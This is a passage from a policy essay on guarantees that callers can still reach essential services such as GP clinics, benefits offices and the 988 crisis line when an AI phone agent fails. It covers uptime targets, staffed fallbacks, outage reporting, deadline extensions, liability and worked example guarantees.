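| Minimum uptime | An outside company rings every five minutes in opening hours, and 99.9% of its calls end in a test booking or reach a person | Health regulators |
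| Maximum time without access | Callers are never without a working route for longer than a set time, counted from the first failed call | Financial regulators, a researcher |
| Staffed route outside the AI | With the agent off, an inspector who rings at the busiest hour reaches a person within 15 minutes | A charity for older people |
| Tested failover and drills | Twice a year, the operator switches the agent off in opening hours without warning and keeps the call records | Health regulators |
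| Outage reports and public data | The operator reports an outage within 30 minutes and publishes how many people tried to get help each month and how many got it | Telecoms regulators, claimant groups |
| Deadline protection | After an outage, anyone with a deadline that week automatically gets ten more working days | Nobody: constructed for comparison |
| Notice, exit plans and limits on dependence | The operator owns its phone number, gets 90 days' notice of any withdrawal and has tested a replacement | Telecoms regulators, a researcher |

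### Uptime and time limits

A minimum uptime protects callers from an agent that keeps breaking down. NHS England advises GP practices to seek assurances about service standards, and gives 99.9% uptime during core surgery hours as an example. Practices are open for ten and a half hours on about 253 weekdays a year, so that standard would allow 2 hours and 40 minutes of downtime a year, all of which could still fall on one Monday morning.

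An operator can meet the target on paper by counting every call the agent picks up. Healthwatch Doncaster describes a patient in serious pain who hung up after her surgery's system kept repeating itself, couldn't understand her and told her to go to A&E. The surgery counted the call as answered. Test calls that must end in a booking are harder to fake. At an assumed ten cents each, one call every five minutes would cost a clinic about $3,200 a year, and one every 15 minutes would cost a third of that. A clinic whose only model supplier offers 99.5% availability would also have to pay for a second supplier.

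A yearly uptime percentage permits a single long outage, which a maximum time without access would rule out. Banks already set such limits, but Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that limiting downtime alone misses silent failures, which he considers typical of AI. He wants firms to decide in advance how inaccurate a service can become before they treat it as failed. For example, a clinic might treat its booking agent as down once one in 20 confirmed bookings is missing from the calendar.

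A company can easily cheat on a time limit by starting the clock late, for example when a manager declares an outage, or by stopping it when a recording starts telling people to ring back tomorrow. The regulator therefore needs the phone company's records. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) similarly criticized an early draft of AB 1609, California's law on reaching a person, for setting a five-minute limit without requiring companies to log their response times. The attorney general would have had to rely on complaints. Keeping a log is cheap, and the main expense is the fallback needed to meet the limit, which is usually staff.

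### A staffed route, and proof that it works

A staffed route protects callers whatever has gone wrong with the AI, and it also helps people whom no agent understands. Re-engage, a British charity for older people, wants the government to guarantee a choice between digital and non-digital access. GB News' *GPs found to have 'forced elderly to book appointments online'* reports that one local NHS body told the charity all its GP practices let patients book online, by phone or in person. But one surgery in its area had turned away an 81-year-old man who tried to book in person, and told him to go online.

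Shelby argues that a fallback which is "documented but not resourced is not a control". An inspector who only reads the plan would miss any staff cuts made since it was written, so inspectors have to test the fallback by phoning at the busiest hour.

Staffing makes this the most expensive of the seven requirements. A regulator could also protect the jobs. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, California restricted the outsourcing of benefits call centres after earlier governors had approved foreign contractors, and a later bill would have extended those protections to automation by AI. Job protections would keep experienced staff employed, but callers would still need a phone number that reaches them without going through the agent.

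Drills catch fallbacks that no longer work. In December 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed new security rules for health data in its *HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Strengthen Cybersecurity*. The rules would require clinics to test their response plans, rank their systems by importance and write procedures for restoring the important ones within 72 hours. Three days may be reasonable for rebuilding a records system, but it is far too long for a phone line to be down.

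An operator could technically comply with a drill rule by warning everyone and testing at the quietest hour, or by checking only that the backup model replies. The drill record should therefore show how many callers got what they needed. Two half-hour drills a year with six staff take only six hours of working time in total.

Preparing a backup model takes more work than naming one. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests that banks choose each backup in advance by taking the model from a different supplier that ranks next best at the skill they need. The gap between the two models' Elo scores (ratings like those used in chess) then roughly indicates how much worse the service would get. The paper adds that any backup needs its own operational, security, legal and risk reviews. An operator that only lists a second model and starts those reviews during an outage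 will finish them too late.

### Reports that arrive in time to help

Outage reports are meant to shorten the time when callers, and the officials who could redirect them, don't know that a line has failed. According to Lerman Senter's *New 911 and 988 Outage Reporting Requirements Take Effect*, the US rule for the 988 crisis line requires the companies that carry or route its calls to notify officials within 30 minutes of discovering a large outage. The companies must then update those officials within two hours of the first notice and file a first report with the regulator within 72 hours of discovering the outage.

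The FCC's *Ensuring the Reliability and Resiliency of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (2024) estimates that reporting 988 outages will cost the whole industry $56,000 once and about $1.4 million a year. The cost is low partly because the companies already had to report 911 outages. Companies must report a 988 outage within 30 minutes. One asked to be allowed to say only that it was investigating an issue, but the FCC refused because officials can't act on a message like that.

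The FCC's outage-reporting threshold would not suit AI agents. An outage counts only if it lasts at least 30 minutes and reaches 900,000 user-minutes, the number of people it could affect multiplied by its length in minutes. An outage at a clinic with 10,000 patients would take an hour and a half to reach that total. An outage across 200 such clinics served by one agent company would reach it in under a minute, so it would count once it lasted 30 minutes. This is a good reason to require both the agent company and the clinic to report outages.

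Monthly figures reveal a slower kind of failure, in which the line works but many people never get through. The Children's Partnership's *New Research Reveals Long Medi-Cal Call Wait Times* (2024) describes a survey of 44 county offices that handle Medi-Cal, California's version of Medicaid. High call volume led more than 30% of the counties to disconnect people calling to renew. The group backed the California Legislature's *SB1289*, a bill to set statewide standards for these call centres and publish the results. For 15 months from April 2023, federal law required every state to report its Medicaid call volumes, waits and abandonment rates for publication, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities.

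A state can satisfy such a rule with a good average. Edwards and Youdelman (2023) warn in *Medicaid Eligibility Call Centers* that the federal figures may hide problems for disabled people and people who speak little English. Operators should publish results for these groups separately. Phone records take little work to publish, but finding out whether callers got help requires calling some of them back. An office that calls 300 people a month and spends ten minutes on each needs 50 hours of staff time a month.

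### Deadlines that move by themselves

Deadline protection keeps people from losing their benefits because of an outage, but it doesn't restore the phone line. If a benefits line failed for more than an hour in the five working days before a deadline, everyone who still had something to do by then would get ten more working days. The office couldn't close a case for a missed interview or document until the new date.

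The extension has to be automatic. Otherwise, an office could comply on paper while making claimants apply for it, perhaps on the same phone line, or prove that they had called. Because an office could also avoid declaring an outage, the rule would also need to cover individuals whose failed call appears in the phone company's records, or whom the agent wrongly told that everything was done. Someone who called from a friend's phone should be able to sign a short statement instead of relying on phone records.

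The main cost of the extension is benefits paid to people who turn out not to qualify. Suppose 2,000 households still have to renew when the line fails on the last day of the month, and each gets $350 a month. A two-week extension pays each household about $160. If 500 of them no longer qualify, that costs the public about $80,000. If 300 eligible households would otherwise have lost $600 each, the loss Homonoff and Somerville found in San Francisco, the rule saves them $180,000. The household figures are invented, but they suggest that the rule could be good value even if a quarter of the people it covers don't qualify. A state would probably need federal permission to apply the rule to SNAP food benefits, because federal law governs renewals.

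### Notice, exit plans and limits on dependence

An operator can be left without an agent for weeks if its supplier withdraws. The FCC requires companies that route 911 calls to notify it if they stop operating (FCC). HHS has proposed requiring companies that handle patient data to tell their clients within 24 hours when they activate a contingency plan. A clinic would at least learn that its agent company was running on its backup, which could be the clinic's first warning of a longer problem.

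Shelby recommends that firms classify each AI system by how important it is and how easily they could replace it. An important system with no substitute needs an exit plan and the board's attention, and the firm should try to redesign it so another supplier's model can take over. A clinic's exit plan would include keeping ownership of its phone number and storing its call scripts in a form another company can use.

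Naming a replacement company that nobody has contacted doesn't guarantee continued access, and neither does a promise of 90 days' notice from a company that goes bankrupt overnight. If replacing the agent takes 60 days, the staffed route has to run for all 60, which requires more than borrowing colleagues from another department for an afternoon. The notice clause takes little work to write, though a supplier may charge for it. Testing a replacement every year could take a clinic several days.

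Limiting how many practices depend on one agent company would address a risk that no single clinic can see. If one company served 100 practices in a region and each had 90 callers at eight o'clock, an outage then would leave 9,000 people looking for help at once. A regulator could cap any company's share of the region's practices, but this would achieve little if its competitors rented the same language model, and it could force some clinics to use a worse agent. In England, no local body could impose the cap. Healthwatch Doncaster says the NHS body that plans services in its area can't order a surgery to adopt one of these systems or switch it off. A public register of which practices depend on which companies would be an easier first step.

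### Would the rules do more harm than good?

While California was debating AB 1609, CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter from the state's chamber of commerce and other industry groups, warned that time limits could force companies to open or expand call centres and lay off other workers to pay for them. It also argued that staff under time pressure would rush complicated calls and make mistakes when checking callers' identities. The letter asked lawmakers to treat "commercially reasonable" practices as a good-faith effort to comply, and the final law includes a similar provision.

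The objection that staffed backup cancels the savings from using an agent is strong where delay does little harm. A library whose agent fails, for example, can take messages until the next day. The objection is weaker for a benefits office, which can often keep enough staff to cover an outage and still cut some posts. It hardly applies to the surgeries in South Yorkshire that hadn't cut any receptionists. One of them still employs eight for more than 16,600 patients, so its staffed route needs a second phone number more than it needs new staff. On a crisis line, people call to speak to a counsellor, so replacing the counsellors with an agent would save money by removing the service itself.

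CalChamber's point about rushed staff applies to every service. An inspector who measures only waiting times will reward staff who get callers off the phone quickly. Reason Foundation would drop the time limits and judge companies on whether customers get their problems solved. For an essential service, it seems better to measure both, since help that comes a week late may be of no use.

Small clinics have a good case against rules that require a lot of paperwork. Physicians Practice's *Small practices face growing cybersecurity burden as federal rules tighten* (2026) reports that many say they lack the money, staff and expertise for HHS's proposed security rules. HHS put the first-year cost at $9 billion, and more than 100 hospital systems and provider groups asked it to withdraw the proposal, according to Medcurity, a company that sells compliance software. HHS now aims to finish the rule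 in July 2027. Most of the $9 billion would go on measures such as encryption and stronger logins, so the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of an access guarantee.

HHS argues in *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) that small and rural providers need strong security too. That is reasonable for patient data, but it doesn't mean every small clinic should review language models, since its agent company can do that once for all its clients. If a thorough failover test costs $50,000 and the company serves 200 clinics, each clinic's share is $250. The clinic would keep the jobs only it can do, such as answering the second number and calling people back.

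Supporters of AI agents can also fairly complain that nobody held staffed phone lines to such standards. In 2023, federal officials sent warning letters to 16 states about their Medicaid call centres, but these fell far short of an enforceable guarantee. Callers in those states waited 25 minutes on average and 29% hung up, according to McKnight's Senior Living's *Long Medicaid call center wait times are preventing people from renewing coverage*. The average wait in the other states was under three minutes. In California, The Children's Partnership found that three of the counties with the most Medi-Cal members kept waits under 15 minutes, so better service was possible.

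There is a good argument for judging AI agents and staff by the same measure, the share of people who get help in time. But agents still need extra rules on backups and exit plans, because a single fault can stop an agent for everyone, whereas when one receptionist is ill, the others keep answering.

Delay is the most serious objection for a benefits office with a bad phone line. Suppose 10,000 people call each month, 60% get help, and an agent would raise that to 75%. Holding the agent back for six months would leave 9,000 people without help they could have had. A full day's outage would affect about 480 callers, of whom 360 would otherwise have got help, so the delay would leave as many people without help as 25 such outages.

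A regulator can avoid most of that damage by letting the office use the agent immediately but requiring it to meet the strict rules before it cuts staff or closes the old route. Until then, people can still get through as they did before. This argument is much weaker for the 988 crisis line, where there is less to gain. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that staff answered about 90% of calls in September 2025 and that the average wait had stayed between 31 and 39 seconds since the line opened.

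### Who is liable when everyone kept their contract?

Suppose the AI agent that answers a clinic's phone stops working for three hours one Monday because its language model has failed. A patient with a worsening infection gives up trying to get through and reaches hospital a day late. The model's supplier promised 99.5% monthly uptime, which allows 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. The agent company promised to restore service within four hours, and it did. The clinic never promised its patients a working phone line. Nobody has broken a contract, and the patient has no contract with either company.

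The FCC settled a similar question in its 988 rules. The Competitive Carriers Association, which represents smaller phone companies, wanted the 30-minute notice period to start only when a supplier told the phone company about an outage. The FCC refused because phone companies would then have less reason to find out about their suppliers' failures. It said they couldn't "contract away" their duties by hiring someone else. The FCC limited this decision to outage notices, but the reasoning fits AI agents well, because a clinic responsible only for the failures it knew about would have a reason not to look for them.

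The operator should therefore owe the guarantee to the caller. It chose the agent, it decides how many staff to keep, and it is the only one of the three that the caller has dealt with. But a small clinic can't inspect its agent company's software, and it would struggle to recover much from a supplier that caps its liability at the fees the clinic paid. The agent company should share the liability for what only it controls, such as failover, capacity and timely warnings, and should have to carry insurance.

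Making the model's supplier liable for every missed call is harder to justify, because the supplier may not know that a clinic is using its model. It could fairly be held liable if it withdrew a model without the notice it had promised, or sold the model specifically for essential services. According to Shelby, the Bank of England is working on how to divide responsibility between AI suppliers and the firms that use their models, but that work covers finance.

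Simple remedies, such as a new appointment or a restored benefit, shouldn't depend on proving fault, because they cost little and people need them quickly. Before awarding compensation for an injury, a court would still have to decide whether the operator broke its guarantee and whether the outage caused the harm. Some injured people would get nothing, because a guarantee that allows ten minutes of downtime doesn't cover harm that occurs during those ten minutes.

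Large damages could also close a crisis charity that had done its best. The FCC exempted crisis centres from its reporting rules because they lack technical expertise and would have to write reports during an outage. For the same reason, the company that routes the calls should be mainly responsible for making sure they get through.

### Guarantees for a clinic, a benefits office and a crisis line

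The length of outage that people can tolerate depends on how quickly delay harms them and how long the fallback takes to reach them:

tolerable outage = time before delay does serious harm − time the fallback needs to reach the caller

The three guarantees below are illustrations. A regulator would have to replace the assumed times with evidence from each service.

| | Small clinic | State benefits office | Crisis line |
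|---|---|---|---|
| Time before serious harm | 30 minutes for an urgent caller, four hours for a same-day appointment | Until a deadline passes, or a few days for a household without food | Possibly minutes |
| Tolerable outage | 10 minutes | One working day, if deadlines move | 80 seconds for each caller |
| Fallback route | Keypad menu run by the phone carrier, then receptionists | Staffed number for urgent cases, paper forms and the front desk | A counsellor at another centre |
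| Remedy | A call back the same day, with the caller's original place in the queue | Ten more working days, and repayment of lost benefits | A discreet call back from a counsellor |

At the clinic, 90 patients ring at eight o'clock, and two receptionists can together take 30 calls an hour. If one caller in ten is urgent and the keypad menu puts those nine first, the receptionists reach them all in about 20 minutes. Urgent callers must reach someone within 30 minutes, so they can tolerate an outage of ten minutes. Patients who need an appointment that day must reach someone by noon. The receptionists need three hours to get through all 90 calls, so these patients could tolerate an hour's outage. The clinic's limit is therefore the ten minutes that urgent callers can tolerate. A recorded message should tell anyone with an emergency to ring for an ambulance at once.

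The clinic can use the phone carrier's log to ring back everyone who didn't get through, in the order they first called. It should reserve some of the day's appointments for them. Otherwise, those appointments would go to people who could walk in, as happened at one of the surgeries in South Yorkshire.

If the benefits office gets as many calls as the office in the earlier backlog example and also has six staff, its queue grows by 40 callers an hour during an outage and shrinks by 20 an hour afterwards. An eight-hour outage leaves 320 people waiting, and clearing the queue takes another two working days. Claimants also need time to hear about the extension and gather their documents, assumed here to be five working days. The total is eight working days, including the day of the outage, so a ten-day extension is enough. A two-day outage would need 11 days, which is longer than the extension,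 so the tolerable outage is one day.

A household without food can't wait that long. The office should staff a separate phone number for these callers throughout the outage and date any new claim from the day of the first failed call. If it has already closed someone's case, it should reopen the case and pay what that person missed.

No one knows how long a suicidal caller can safely wait. The Veterans Crisis Line told the FCC that as many as three people in the US may die by suicide in any 30 minutes, and argued that companies should report shorter outages too. The FCC kept its 30-minute reporting threshold but asked its staff to study the question. The 988 network already has a much stricter limit. According to GAO, a call generally moves to a national backup centre if a local centre doesn't answer within two minutes. If a counsellor at the local centre takes 40 seconds to answer, an AI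 agent can use at most 80 seconds of the two minutes.

The network has to keep counting the two minutes until a counsellor speaks. Otherwise, an agent that answers but says nothing could keep callers waiting. An inspector could test this by calling a centre whose agent has been set to answer and stay silent.

The backup centres also need spare staff. In September 2025, people called 988 about 640 times an hour, so a half-hour failure of an agent used nationwide would affect around 320 callers. Surges in text messages have already led to long waits, with the average wait for a reply ranging from 44 seconds in the best month to more than 12 minutes in the worst.

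People who call the Spanish-language service have no such backup, because the national backup centres work only in English. That service shouldn't put an AI agent in front of its counsellors until another Spanish-speaking centre can take its calls.

A call back is the only useful remedy for someone in crisis, but it can put them in danger if an abusive partner picks up the phone. The counsellor should call as soon as possible and not name the helpline until they know who has answered. The FCC considered requiring phone companies to pass on the numbers of callers who couldn't get through, but decided it first needed to find out whether this was technically possible. When an AI agent has answered the call, the centre will usually have the number already.
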